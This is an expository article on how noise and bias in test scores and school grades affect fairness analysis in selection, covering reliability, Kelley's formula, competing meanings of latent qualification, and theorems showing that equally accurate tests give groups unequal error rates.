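# True qualification and noisy scores: test results and school grades as imperfect estimates in fairness analysis

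## True qualification, observed scores and the errors between them

Colleges, employers and licensing bodies use test results, school grades and interviewers' ratings to estimate the ability or suitability they want to select for, which nobody can observe directly. Research on fairness in selection asks whether equally qualified people have equal chances whatever their race, sex or background, so it needs some account of how these scores relate to qualification. American researchers in educational and employment testing began working on this problem after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace several of the fairness definitions that computer scientists now apply to algorithms back to papers from the decade after 1966. One of the first of those researchers, the psychologist Robert Guion, called discrimination unfair when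 two people equally likely to succeed in a job are not equally likely to get it. He also recognized that an employer can only estimate the probability of success before hiring someone, and observes success or failure only afterwards.

Suppose two applicants to a college both scored 1300 on the SAT, the American admissions test scored from 400 to 1600. One belongs to a group with a mean score of 1000, the other to a group with a mean of 1100. The two applicants may differ considerably in ability despite their equal scores. More surprisingly, their expected abilities can differ even when the test is equally accurate for both groups and favours neither. Fairness analyses often rely on the natural but unstated assumption that equal scores mean equal ability when they match people on the score and look for differences in how the college treats them.

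### The measurement model

Let θ (theta) stand for the latent qualification, the ability or suitability that the decision-maker wants to select on. Let X be the observed score, meaning whatever test result, grade or rating serves as an estimate of θ. Then

X = θ + bias + noise.

People disagree about whether θ should be, for example, what a student knows now or what the student could achieve at college, but the algebra is the same for any fixed choice.

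Noise is error that averages to zero over repeated measurement. A student may guess right on one question and wrong on the next, but her luck would cancel out if she could take an endless series of equivalent tests without learning or tiring. Score bias is error that systematically raises or lowers one group's scores relative to another's at the same θ. A longer test or a second one reduces noise but not bias, and it makes people more confident in scores that are still biased.

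College Board's *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024) gives an example of an error that does not average out. The digital SAT is adaptive. Each section has two halves, and a student's answers in the first determine whether the second is easier or harder. Statisticians simulated 61,000 test-takers of known ability and scored each of them by both routes. A test-taker with a true section score of 680 could expect 680 by the harder route and about 700 by the easier one. The scatter of individual results around each average is noise, but the difference of about 20 points between the averages is systematic. Hardly anyone could exploit this difference, because a strong student would have to get first-half questions wrong to reach the easier route, and in mathematics even a perfect second half would then bring the score to at most 580. The error depends on the route rather than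 the student's group, but it would turn into score bias if, among equally able students, members of one group ended up on the wrong route more often.

The most direct measure of noise is the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of the noise in the units of the score itself. Precision is one divided by the noise variance, so higher precision means a more informative score. Reliability, ρ (rho), is a share, the part of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences between people:

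ρ = Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + Var(noise)).

Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, use this ratio for panels of raters who judge job applicants or grant proposals. It runs from 0, where scores are all noise, to 1, where they have no noise. College Board computes the same quantity as one minus the ratio of the squared standard error to the variance of the scores. Reliability therefore depends on the population taking the test as well as on the test itself. An exam with a standard error of 41 points has a reliability of 0.96 in a population whose scores have a standard deviation of 200, but 0.83 in a pool of applicants with a standard deviation of 100, even though it measures each person equally precisely in both. Any calculation about a group must therefore use the reliability within that group.

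### How tests and grades go wrong

A digital SAT section score comes from 50 questions in reading and writing or 40 in mathematics, a small sample of those the test could have contained. A student who knows the words in one sample may not know those in another. A bad night's sleep also adds noise. Coaching is harder to classify because its effect depends on what it teaches. Teaching algebra raises both θ and X, but teaching pacing and the elimination of wrong answers may raise only X. If one group buys more of that second kind of coaching than another, the extra points are score bias.

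For the older paper SAT, the *SAT Suite of Assessments Administration Report* on 37,688 Connecticut eleventh-graders in spring 2019 gives a reliability of 0.96 to 0.97 for the total score and an average standard error of 41 points. It also estimates that the totals of two equally able students would differ by about 95 points or more on one form, and about 105 or more on another, at most one time in ten. According to College Board's *SAT Participation in the Class of 2025 Surpasses 2 Million Test Takers* (2025), 97% of SAT takers in that class took the digital test. College Board approves a version of that test only if its estimated reliability is at least 0.90 for each section. In College Board's simulations of the digital test, the typical error was about 19 points in reading and writing and 21 in mathematics, which would combine to about 28 points on the total.

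All these figures probably overstate the test's reliability. The Connecticut estimates rest on a statistical model of the answers from a single sitting, which cannot distinguish low ability from a headache that hurts a student's performance throughout the test. The digital estimates rest on simulated students, who aren't subject to such effects. Across different days, the reliability of a real student's total is likely to be somewhat lower than 0.96, though still high compared with most things admissions officers look at. College Board's guide to score reports advises students to think of their ability as a range, not a point.

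A teacher bases a school grade on months of watching a pupil and marking many pieces of work, and an admissions office then averages the grades from several years. This averaging removes much of the noise. If a single rating has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula, which Bartoš and Martinková apply to panels of raters, gives the reliability of the average of J independent ratings as Jr / (Jr + 1 − r). Ten ratings with a reliability of only 0.45 each therefore have an average with a reliability of 0.89. By the same arithmetic, a transcript with twenty or thirty marks might be about as reliable as a test, provided that the errors in the marks are independent.

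Errors in school grades are often shared across many marks. A lenient teacher raises every mark she gives, and a school with generous standards raises whole transcripts. Students who choose harder courses may get lower averages than they would have in easier ones. Many teachers also count punctuality, effort or behaviour, which may or may not be part of what the college wants to select on. A transcript has no standard error, because schools don't teach the same pupil the same course twice and compare the marks. Where someone does calculate a reliability for grade averages, a high value would show that a student's marks agree with each other, but they could agree because they share an error rather than because they match the student's true qualification, θ.

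Errors of this sort count as noise or bias depending on how they are distributed between the groups. The lenient teacher's marking is noise in a comparison between the groups if pupils from both are equally likely to have her, but it is score bias if lenient marking is more common in the schools that one group attends.

### Kelley's formula

Back to the two applicants with 1300. Assume that the test has no score bias and is equally reliable in both groups. Within a group g, θ has some mean μ_g, and because the noise averages to zero, X has the same mean. Because the noise is unrelated to θ, the covariance of θ and X is simply the variance of θ. Assume too that θ and the noise follow normal curves. Then θ and X have the joint normal distribution that Bartoš and Martinková write down for their raters, and the expected value of θ at each score lies on a straight line. The line passes through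 the point where θ and X both equal μ_g, and its slope is

Cov(θ, X) / Var(X) = Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + Var(noise)) = ρ.

So the expected qualification of someone in group g with score X is

E[θ | X, g] = μ_g + ρ(X − μ_g) = ρX + (1 − ρ)μ_g.

This is Kelley's formula, named after the American psychologist Truman Kelley. It moves the estimate from the observed score towards the group average, and moves it further when the score is noisier. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The adjustment is needed because, in a group with a mean of 1000, more people have a θ of 1250 than a θ of 1350. A score of 1300 can come from someone with a θ of 1250 on a lucky day or someone with a θ of 1350 on an unlucky one. The first case is more common, so the average θ among people who score 1300 is below 1300.

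With a reliability of 0.8, the applicant from the group with a mean of 1000 has an expected θ of 0.8 × 1300 + 0.2 × 1000 = 1240. The applicant from the other group has an expected θ of 0.8 × 1300 + 0.2 × 1100 = 1260. The score cancels when we subtract one from the other, so at any equal score, the expected abilities of members of two groups differ by (1 − ρ) times the gap between the group means. Here the difference is 0.2 × 100 = 20 points, and at a reliability of 0.96 it would be 4. This difference is one possible reason why members of a lower-scoring group may do less well at college than others with the same score, even if the test is unbiased.

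A 20-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty about either person. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 200, the θ of people who scored 1300 varies around the estimate with a standard deviation of 80 points. If we pick one such person at random from each group, there is a 43% chance that the one from the group with the *lower* mean is abler. So equal scores do not show that the two applicants are equally able, and we can conclude from Kelley's formula only that the applicant from the group with the higher mean is slightly more likely to be the abler one.

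Many people will object even to the tilt, because one applicant loses 20 points to the other over a fact about third parties. The designers of the digital SAT faced a similar problem when they tried a scoring method that combines a student's answers with a prior assumption about how ability varies in the population. The method gave good results, but they rejected it for the section scores on the ground that it brings in information unrelated to the student's performance. They kept it for choosing which second half of a section each student gets, and for the feedback on eight content areas, some of which rests on as few as four questions. The scores that colleges receive are therefore not shrunk, and a college that wanted Kelley's estimates would have to compute them itself. Whether the law would let it use group means in that way is a separate question.

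The objection also has a statistical side. If an applicant in the first group has a θ of 1300, her scores over many sittings would average 1300, but her Kelley estimates would average 1240. Although the formula is right on average across all the people in a group who share a score, it is wrong on average for a particular person who is far from the group's mean. Brennan (2022), in *Regressed Score Estimates*, also argues that the seemingly innocuous assumption of a straight-line relation is inconsistent with some of the traditional assumptions of classical test theory, the framework from which the model of true score plus error comes. As long as its assumptions hold, the formula still estimates the average ability of people in a group with a given score, but an applicant might reasonably want an estimate of her own ability instead.

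A more serious problem with applying the formula is that nobody observes μ_g, the group's mean in θ. The worked example used the mean of the scores instead, which is legitimate only if the test has no score bias. Suppose that the test understates everyone in the first group by 100 points, and that both groups have a true mean of 1100. The distributions of scores are unchanged, but a score of 1300 in the first group now corresponds to an unbiased 1400, and the expected θ is 0.8 × 1400 + 0.2 × 1100 = 1340. The applicant who was 20 points behind is now 80 points ahead. A bias of only 20 points would bring the two level. The scores alone cannot distinguish these cases. People who dispute whether a test is fair are very often disputing the true size of the gap between the groups, so using the observed means in Kelley's formula assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

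### Right and wrong decisions at a cut-off

Most selection ends in a yes or a no. The college sets a cut-off on X, and behind it lies some standard on θ that it would apply if it could. Each applicant is then above or below the standard in truth, and above or below the cut-off on paper. College Board's simulations of the digital SAT supply counts for all four combinations. Its benchmark for college readiness in mathematics serves as the cut-off, and these are the results per 10,000 simulated test-takers:

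| | Observed score below benchmark | Observed score at or above benchmark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score below benchmark | 4,879 | 284 | 5,163 |
| True score at or above benchmark | 250 | 4,587 | 4,837 |
| Total | 5,129 | 4,871 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly qualified people who pass (4,587 out of 4,837, or 94.8%), and specificity is the share of truly unqualified people who fail (4,879 out of 5,163, or 94.5%). The predictive values are calculated among people with the same result rather than the same true qualification. The positive predictive value is the share of those who pass who are truly qualified (4,587 out of 4,871, or 94.2%), and the negative predictive value is the share of those who fail who are truly unqualified (4,879 out of 5,129, or 95.1%). A qualified applicant worried about rejection would look at the sensitivity, while a dean who wants to know how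 many of this year's students are unqualified would look at the positive predictive value.

Most writers on fairness use "false positive rate" for the share of unqualified people who pass, which is one minus the specificity and comes to 5.5% in the table. Bartoš and Martinková use it for the share of those selected who are unqualified, which is one minus the positive predictive value and comes to 5.8%. The two rates are close here, but they can differ greatly when few applicants are qualified.

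The percentages in the middle nineties are partly due to the high reliability of the simulated test and partly to the benchmark's position near the middle of the distribution. Bartoš and Martinková study the common case in which a committee wants to fill a fixed number of places with the best people. Each person wrongly admitted then takes the place of someone wrongly rejected, so sensitivity and positive predictive value are equal. Under the normal model, they depend only on the reliability and the proportion selected. At a reliability of 0.8, a college that admits half its applicants on their scores admits 85% of the truly best half, while one that admits a tenth admits only about two thirds of the truly best tenth. Bartoš and Martinková note that even these figures are optimistic, because they account for noise but not for ratings that measure the wrong thing.

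Researchers have proposed or examined each of these measures as a test of fairness, requiring it to be equal across groups. Hutchinson and Mitchell date equal sensitivity to a 1973 paper by Nancy Cole and equal positive predictive value to a paper by Robert Linn from the same year, though Linn did not recommend that criterion. Equal specificity and equal negative predictive value followed in a 1976 article by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick.

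Checking any of them, though, requires knowing who is truly qualified. College Board could fill in the rows of its table because its statisticians had assigned every simulated student a true score. An admissions office does not know its applicants' true scores (θ), so it has to substitute a criterion (Y), some later outcome such as first-year grades or graduation, and count those who did well on it as qualified. Robert Thorndike, another psychologist in the 1970s debates, complained that earlier work had treated the criterion as a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". First-year grades depend on how strict the teacher is and how hard the course is, so they are another noisy and possibly biased observed score (X).

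## What the unobserved quantity could be

First-year performance is only one thing a college might mean by qualification. In a made-up example, a student named Maya scored 1200 on the SAT. Her school offers no calculus and has had trouble keeping mathematics teachers, but the teachers who know her think she is very capable. Her score can be accurate or far too low, depending on what θ stands for.

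### Four readings of one score

Classical test theory takes θ to be the average score Maya would get over many sittings, which it calls her true score. Nobody can resit a test without remembering the last attempt, so Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, in their 1968 textbook, imagined brainwashing the test-taker between sittings. If Maya's average would be 1200, then 1200 is exactly the right score for her, however bad her school was. No test can have score bias under this definition, because anything that lowers Maya's score at every sitting also lowers the average that defines θ. The psychometrician Borsboom (2009), in *Latent variables*, objects that the true score does not adequately represent the attribute the tester set out to measure.

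The unobserved quantity might be a real trait, such as reasoning skill, that causes the scores and exists whether or not anyone tests it. Suppose some questions use notation Maya's school never taught, and equally skilled students from other schools average 1240. Her score is then 40 points too low, and resitting the test would not reveal the error.

A college might care instead about later performance. In the 1960s Anne Cleary proposed a definition of test bias based on prediction, which Hutchinson and Mitchell quote: a test is biased for a group if predictions from a common regression line are consistently too high or too low for its members. Suppose students like Maya struggle with first-year mathematics and end the year with the same grades as everyone else who scored 1200. The score then predicts their first-year grades accurately. But if they catch up, and their final-year grades match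 those of students who entered with 1280, the score is 80 points too low for predicting final-year grades.

Finally, θ could be what Maya would have achieved under fair conditions. She might have scored 1350 with the teaching that students at well-funded schools get, which would make her actual score 150 points too low. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) defines such a quantity for use in algorithms, namely the features a person would have if protected attributes such as race or sex had no effect on them.

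The last reading is easy to confuse with the real trait. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) describes the true grade as the one a student should have received without discrimination. If a prejudiced teacher marked Maya's essay down, we can remove the discrimination by marking the same essay again fairly. But if the discrimination was in how the state funded her school, she would have written a different essay without it.

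Two people could agree on all these facts about Maya and still disagree about whether the test is fair to her.

### Construct space and observed space

Computer scientists often discuss this choice using terms from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016). The construct space contains the features a college would like to base its decisions on, such as intelligence, diligence or grit. The observed space contains the data it has, such as SAT scores or answers to a survey about grit, and the decision space contains the outcomes. So θ belongs to the construct space and X to the observed space. Each space has a distance that measures how similar two people are for the task, and a procedure is fair under the paper's definition if people who are close in the construct space get similar outcomes.

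Nobody can observe the construct space, so a college has to assume something about it. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that distances between people are nearly the same in the observed space as in the construct space, so the college can take scores at face value. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. The first assumption is about the measurement and the second is about the people. Both can hold if the groups' scores are also alike, but they conflict when the scores differ. Suppose one group averages 1000 and another 1100, as in the earlier example of Kelley's formula. Taking scores at face value implies a true gap near 100 points, while assuming equality implies a gap near zero. Both assumptions are false if the true gap is 60 points and the test adds 40.

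Each assumption justifies a different kind of rule. If scores are accurate, a college can be fair by treating people with similar scores similarly, although any yes-or-no decision will separate some applicants who are almost identical. If the groups are equal, the college can avoid discrimination by giving them similar outcomes overall. But if there is a true gap of 60 points, equal admission rates would discriminate against the higher-scoring group, because some of its members would lose places to less qualified applicants. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that people who suspect that a test is biased often assume the groups are equal because they have no other knowledge of the construct space.

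They also suggest that standard statistical techniques can deal with purely random noise while keeping the face-value assumption. This is slightly hasty, because one such technique, shrinkage, does not take equal scores from different groups at face value.

Friedler and colleagues describe three philosophies of admission. A college might select for achievement at the time of application, for innate potential at birth, or for what applicants would be like if their class backgrounds had been equal. Only the third commits the college to treating the groups as equal. Their axiom "we're all equal" can mean either that the groups are equal or that they differ but the college should act as if they did not, because the causes were outside the applicants' control. They argue that one axiom can cover both meanings because the mathematics is the same. That may be true for admission rates, but the two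 meanings have different consequences for teaching. A student whose preparation the test underestimated arrives ready for calculus, while a student whose school failed to prepare her has to be taught what she missed.

### Potential and unjust causes

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, separate these two cases by adding a potential space before the construct space. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they distinguish the potential people are born with from the abilities they go on to develop. "Life's bias" is their name for whatever leads people with the same potential to develop different abilities, and "measurement bias" comes in between ability and score. Of Maya's missing 150 points, then, measurement bias accounts for 40 and life's bias for 110. (Her 1350 is not a measure of innate potential, though. It also depends on what counts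 as a fair upbringing and on how hard she would have worked.)

They start from a rule they extract from Friedler and colleagues: a decision-maker should equalize selection rates if and only if there is measurement bias and the groups are equal in ability. The moral case for the rule is that people should not be disadvantaged by things they are not responsible for. Maya is responsible for neither the notation in the test questions nor her school's staffing. So if it is wrong for her to lose a place over the 40 points, it seems equally wrong for her to lose one over the 110.

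This argument is too broad, because some differences in ability may be just. Luck egalitarians, who object to inequalities for which people are not responsible, can accept those that result from people's choices. Rawls accepted some inequalities that reflect native endowments. Some philosophers think it is never unjust for parents to read bedtime stories to their children, even if the custom is more common in one culture and raises test scores there. Hertweck and colleagues therefore revise the rule so that it calls for equal selection rates if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or *unjust* life's bias. Whether the revised rule applies depends on one's theory of justice as well as on the facts.

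They then give two counterexamples to their own rule. In one, there is no case for equal rates even though the groups have equal potential and the difference between them has an unjust cause. A group that suffers discrimination has to live near chemical factories, and pollution makes a severe congenital disorder more common among its children. A therapy before birth cures the disorder but causes regular migraines. A perfectly accurate test would select more of this group for treatment. Equalizing the rates would mean treating someone healthy or leaving someone ill, and no patient has any reason to want that.

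The other example has rescue drones searching a flooded region. The drones save more people per flight in the crowded city, where most of one group lives, than in the suburbs, where most of the other lives. A system that maximizes the number of rescues might give city residents ten times the suburban residents' chance of survival. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness requires more equal chances, even if everyone chose freely where to live and no injustice caused the pattern. They admit that this example is less robust than the first. They conclude that we have to ask what a decision does for the people affected, as well as what caused the differences between them.

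College places differ from the therapy because most rejected applicants wanted a place, so they have a reason to prefer another rule. But Hertweck and colleagues point out that a university that is too demanding for a student's present skills may harm her. A place could help or harm Maya, depending on whether the college teaches calculus from the beginning.

The revised rule is also the same whatever the size of the bias. Suppose two groups with equal potential differ by 60 points in ability for reasons nobody considers unjust, and measurement bias adds another 40 points to the gap in their test scores. The rule requires equal selection rates because there is some measurement bias, even though a perfect test would still show a 60-point gap.

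### Evidence for a choice

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses "construct" for an unobservable idea such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness, and "construct validity" for how well a measurement captures it. The paper treats validity as a matter of degree and divides the evidence for it into seven kinds.

Content validity is the most relevant to choosing between the four readings, because it requires people to state what they mean by the construct. They can then ask whether the test covers what belongs to the construct and nothing else. A college that wants reasoning skill should object to questions that depend on unfamiliar notation. A college that wants students ready for its calculus course might keep those questions, since its lecturers use the same notation.

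Scores need only look plausible to have face validity. To have convergent validity, they should agree with established measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach mention Sarah Wysocki, a teacher whose "value-added" score, calculated from changes in her pupils' test results, was low despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Agreement is less informative when two measures could share an error, for example because both tests use the same notation. Scores have discriminant validity if they track other attributes, such as family income, only as closely as the construct itself does. To check this for Maya's test, we would need to know how closely reasoning skill is related to income, which is part of what people disagree about.

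Predictive validity concerns whether scores predict other things that should be related to the construct, and hypothesis validity is about whether they support substantive theories about it. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the scores. Value-added scores, for example, encouraged teachers to teach to the test. A college could accept all the other evidence for a test's validity and still stop using the test because of its effects on schools.

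This evidence can show that a test measures a stated construct poorly, but it does not settle whether a college should select for present skill or for what applicants would have achieved at better schools. Jacobs and Wallach themselves regard disputes between different understandings of a construct as disputes about values.

Even when the construct is settled, the evidence may be ambiguous. One widely used value-added system consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white and poorer pupils. Jacobs and Wallach consider it possible that more effective teachers avoided those schools, but "far more likely" that the scores reflected social inequalities. Their judgement may well be right, but it must rest on other knowledge, because the low scores fit both explanations.

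### Whether data can fix the gap

A sceptic could say that this is true of latent variables in general, and that θ is just a place to put one's prior beliefs about groups. The algebra gives the sceptic a good deal of support. If group g has a mean qualification of μ_g and the test shifts all its members' scores by b_g, then the group's mean score is

E[X | g] = μ_g + b_g.

The scores give only the sum of ability and bias, so testing a million more people would measure a 100-point gap more precisely but would not help determine how much of it is due to each.

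Examining questions separately does not solve the problem. If every question is harder for one group by the equivalent of the same drop in ability, the answers look exactly as they would if the group had a lower θ. Researchers therefore often assume that certain questions, called anchors, are free of bias, and compare the groups on those. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) explains that this assumption makes the distribution of the trait identifiable, meaning that the data could in principle determine it. A recent review, *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), warns that when the anchors are uncertain, researchers may confuse biased questions with real group differences and need information from another source. Designers of algorithms have the same difficulty with recorded outcomes. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges that these outcomes may not match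 the construct space, and that the available data usually cannot show whether they do.

If a test understates θ by b points for a whole group, Kelley's formula gives an expected θ that is b points too low for each member, however reliable the test is.

How much this matters depends on what θ means. If θ is the average over many sittings, b is zero by definition and the scores do determine the gap, but only because this definition rules out bias in the test. If θ is later performance, the college eventually sees outcomes for the students it admitted, though college grades may have biases of their own. The objection is strongest when θ is a real trait or achievement under fair conditions. Even then, an experiment that gave some students better teaching could measure the average rise in their scores, though not how much teaching is needed for conditions to be fair.

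How the scores are used also matters. Borsboom explains in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?* that a test that is biased between groups may still be useful for ordering people within each group. A college that compared Maya only with her classmates would not need to know b if the bias lowered all their scores equally. But if the bias came from a second attribute that varied among the classmates, such as private tuition in the notation, it would also distort their ranking.

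### Realists and their rivals

Some sceptics go further and doubt that θ refers to anything. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, reply that the statistical models make sense only if latent variables exist independently of measurement. Their main argument is that we can be mistaken about people's positions on a latent variable only if those people have true positions on it. For example, if John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, the model still gives a probability that this ordering is mistaken and John is less intelligent.

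Operationalists hold that latent traits exist only through the equations that define them, as Peterson puts it in *Methodological empiricism*. Borsboom and colleagues object that each set of questions would then measure a different thing. On the adaptive digital SAT, for example, students answer different questions, yet colleges compare all the totals on one scale, and an operationalist would have a hard time explaining why that comparison is justified.

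Constructivists, who regard a latent variable as something people construct, have a better case with socioeconomic status, which is a convenient summary of things like income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise changes someone's status, and it would be odd to say that the status caused the pay rise. Borsboom and colleagues accept that such summaries need not exist independently of what they summarise, but they think psychological testing normally relies on the reverse assumption, that a trait produces the answers.

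College qualification is probably a composite, like socioeconomic status, that combines algebra, reading, persistence and other things in proportions the college has to choose. The argument from error still applies even if no single trait of qualification exists, because a college can be wrong about how much algebra Maya knows, and therefore about the total.

Realism also supports fewer conclusions than people might hope. A model's good fit does not prove that the trait is real, since a series of coin tosses, treated as answers to test questions, fits one of the standard models perfectly. The existence of a true gap also does not help anyone find its size. And Borsboom and colleagues insist that these models explain differences between people, not how any one person arrived at her answers. The sentence "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" really compares Einstein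 with other people. The same caution applies to Maya's 1350. Scores from students at better schools show how those students did, and we need a further assumption to conclude that Maya would have responded to the teaching as they did.

The dispute has recently resurfaced in work on testing language models. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) contrasts Borsboom's realism with the approach of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane. Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores, rather than whether the construct is real. The paper objects that their approach makes validity extremely broad and offers little help in developing a theory of the construct. It argues for nomological networks, theories that connect a construct to other constructs and to things we can observe.

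A network of this kind would partly answer the sceptic, because it brings in observations that can test claims the scores from one sitting can't. If unfamiliar notation lowers the scores of students like Maya by 40 points, a short lesson in the notation should recover most of those points without improving performance on reasoning tasks that don't use it. A different result would count against this explanation.

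### Taking the score as it stands

A sceptic who leaves θ out and uses X directly still relies on a measurement model, as Jacobs and Wallach show with income as a measure of socioeconomic status. Using recorded income this way assumes that status equals income and that the records contain no error. Under these assumptions, a wealthy artist with a low income has low status, which is plainly wrong.

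Treating an SAT score as the qualification itself likewise assumes that both noise and bias are zero. College Board's own standard errors show that the noise is not zero. Zero bias is what Borsboom calls a point hypothesis, which picks one exact value from a continuous range, and such hypotheses are usually false. So someone who treats the 100-point gap as the true difference in qualification has a prior belief just as definite as someone who assumes that the groups are equal.

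A college could avoid this problem by treating the test as a contest, in which the highest scorers win places regardless of what their scores show about them. But it could then no longer claim to admit the most qualified applicants, which is usually its reason for having a test.

None of this determines which value of b to use instead of zero. But once θ and b are written down, an analyst can try several values of b and see which conclusions change. The order of the two applicants who scored 1300 changes at a bias of 20 points, so people who disagree about them can look for evidence on whether the bias is larger than that.

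## Mathematical results: equal measurement gives unequal error rates

Suppose that b is zero and the test is equally noisy for everyone, so that people with the same θ have the same distribution of scores whatever their group. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. In *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) proved that such a test generally makes mistakes at different rates in groups that differ in θ. They found that several of their colleagues expected the rates to be equal.

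### The theorem

Suppose a college wants to accept everyone whose θ is above some standard, and it accepts everyone whose score is above some cut-off, using the same standard and cut-off for both groups. Suppose also that θ is normally distributed within each group, with the same spread but different means, and that the noise is normal too. Then sensitivity and positive predictive value are higher in the group with the higher mean, while specificity and negative predictive value are higher in the group with the lower mean.

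Take the two groups from the example of Kelley's formula, and assume that their true means are 1000 and 1100, that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 200, and that the reliability is 0.8. If the standard and the cut-off are both 1200, the normal model gives these rates:

| | Group with mean 1000 | Group with mean 1100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 13.2% | 28.8% |
| Accepted | 15.9% | 30.9% |
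| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 81.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 64.4% | 75.8% |
| Specificity | 93.5% | 89.5% |
| Negative predictive value | 96.5% | 92.2% |

Anyone with a θ of 1250 has a 71% chance of passing, in either group. Yet 22.5% of the qualified people in the lower-scoring group fail, compared with 18.8% in the higher-scoring group. The higher-scoring group could also complain, because 7.8% of its rejected members are qualified, compared with 3.5% in the lower-scoring group.

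Borsboom and colleagues explain the difference in sensitivity with a smaller example. Everyone has a θ of either 1 or 2, and the standard and the cut-off are both 0, so everyone is qualified and the only possible mistake is to reject someone. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the test rejects about 16% of people with a θ of 1 and 2% of people with a θ of 2. In the lower-scoring group, 80% of people have a θ of 1 and 20% have a θ of 2, so the test wrongly rejects 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 13%. The other group has the opposite proportions, and the test wrongly rejects about 5%.

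This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate it with 50 women and 50 men looking for work. The police hire 80% of their applicants and the fire department hires 30%, regardless of sex. But 40 of the women apply to the police and 40 of the men apply to the fire department, so 35 women and only 20 men find jobs. Levels of θ correspond to the departments. The qualified people in the lower-scoring group are more often just above the standard, where a little bad luck is enough to fail them.

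The proof rests on the same idea. Write S for being qualified and A for being accepted, and let the group's mean μ rise while its spread σ stays fixed. Differentiating the logarithms of the two rates gives

d/dμ ln P(A | S) = (E[θ | A, S] − E[θ | S]) / σ²

d/dμ ln P(S | A) = (E[θ | A, S] − E[θ | A]) / σ².

Both right-hand sides are positive because people who are both qualified and accepted are abler on average than qualified people as a whole (for sensitivity) and than accepted people as a whole (for positive predictive value). So both rates rise with the mean, and by symmetry specificity and negative predictive value fall.

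Borsboom and colleagues simulated two equally large groups whose mean abilities were one standard deviation apart. They selected the top 5% or 25% of the combined group, using tests with reliabilities from 0.70 to 1. Sensitivity differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points, and this gap changed little with reliability unless the test was almost perfect. The gap in positive predictive value grew quickly as reliability dropped, reaching about 20 points. Specificity and negative predictive value differed less, and their differences became serious only when a larger share of people was selected.

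These gaps are negligible at a reliability of 0.95. But people decide where to apply partly based on their scores, so reliability is lower among the applicants to any one college than among test-takers in general.

A more reliable test would shrink all the gaps, but test designers already make tests about as reliable as time and money allow. Giving a longer test to only the lower-scoring group would narrow the gaps in sensitivity and positive predictive value but widen the other two. Borsboom and colleagues suggest giving extra questions to anyone in either group who scores near the cut-off. They call this the dog bone method because a scatter plot of scores against ability would then be shaped like a dog bone.

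### Corrections and a more general version

Romeijn later returned to the theorem with the philosopher Remco Heesen. In *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, Heesen and Romeijn (2022) leave the result for groups with equal spreads as it was, but they correct two errors in the treatment of groups with unequal spreads. The original paper had the inequalities for specificity and negative predictive value the wrong way round. It also suggested that the ratio of a group's mean to its standard deviation is what matters, which is true only if the standard happens to be zero. The relevant quantity is the distance from the standard θ_c to the group's mean, measured in the group's own standard deviations:

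(μ_g − θ_c) / σ_g.

Suppose this quantity is larger for group H than for group L. If H also has the larger spread, then H must have the higher sensitivity and positive predictive value. If L has the larger spread, then L must have the higher specificity and negative predictive value. In each case the theorem doesn't determine how the groups compare on the other two measures, but selection invariance still fails because it requires all four to be equal across groups.

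Heesen and Romeijn also show that the result holds without normal curves or even a score. It requires only that the chance of acceptance rise with θ in the same way for both groups, and that the distributions of θ share a log-concave shape, which roughly means a single peak and tails that thin out at least as fast as an exponential curve. The theorem therefore applies to interviews and committees as well as tests, provided that they treat people with equal θ equally. Heesen and Romeijn had already applied it to scientific peer review and suggested that it may produce a conservative bias there.

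The one exception is when the upper tail is exactly exponential, in which case both groups have the same sensitivity. An exponential tail has the same shape from any point onwards, so the qualified members of the two groups have the same distribution. The positive predictive values still differ. The theorem also does not cover groups whose distributions have different shapes, such as when one group has many very strong and very weak students and the other has mostly average ones.

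### Equal measurement and equal prediction

A test has prediction invariance if the same score predicts the same later performance in every group. The psychometrician Roger Millsap proved in 1997 that a test with measurement invariance will generally lack prediction invariance if the groups differ in mean θ.

If college grades depend on θ in the same way in both groups, a prediction line fitted to the higher-scoring group will overpredict the other group's grades, even though the test is unbiased. The cause is shrinkage, which also put the expected θ of the two applicants who scored 1300 at 1240 and 1260.

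A tester could make the two lines coincide by biasing the test against the lower-scoring group. If the test took 25 points off everyone in that group, a score of 1300 would correspond to an unbiased 1325, and the expected θ would be 0.8 × 1325 + 0.2 × 1000 = 1260, the same as in the other group. So equal prediction for two groups that differ in θ is normally a sign of bias. A biased test does not necessarily predict equally, however, because a bias of 10 or 60 points would leave the predictions unequal.

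The conflict disappears if the groups have equal means or the test has no noise. It could also disappear by coincidence, for example if the college gave the lower-scoring group extra teaching that raised its grades by just the right amount. Millsap's *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) sets out conditions under which the prediction lines can differ even when both the tests and the criterion measure the same thing in every group.

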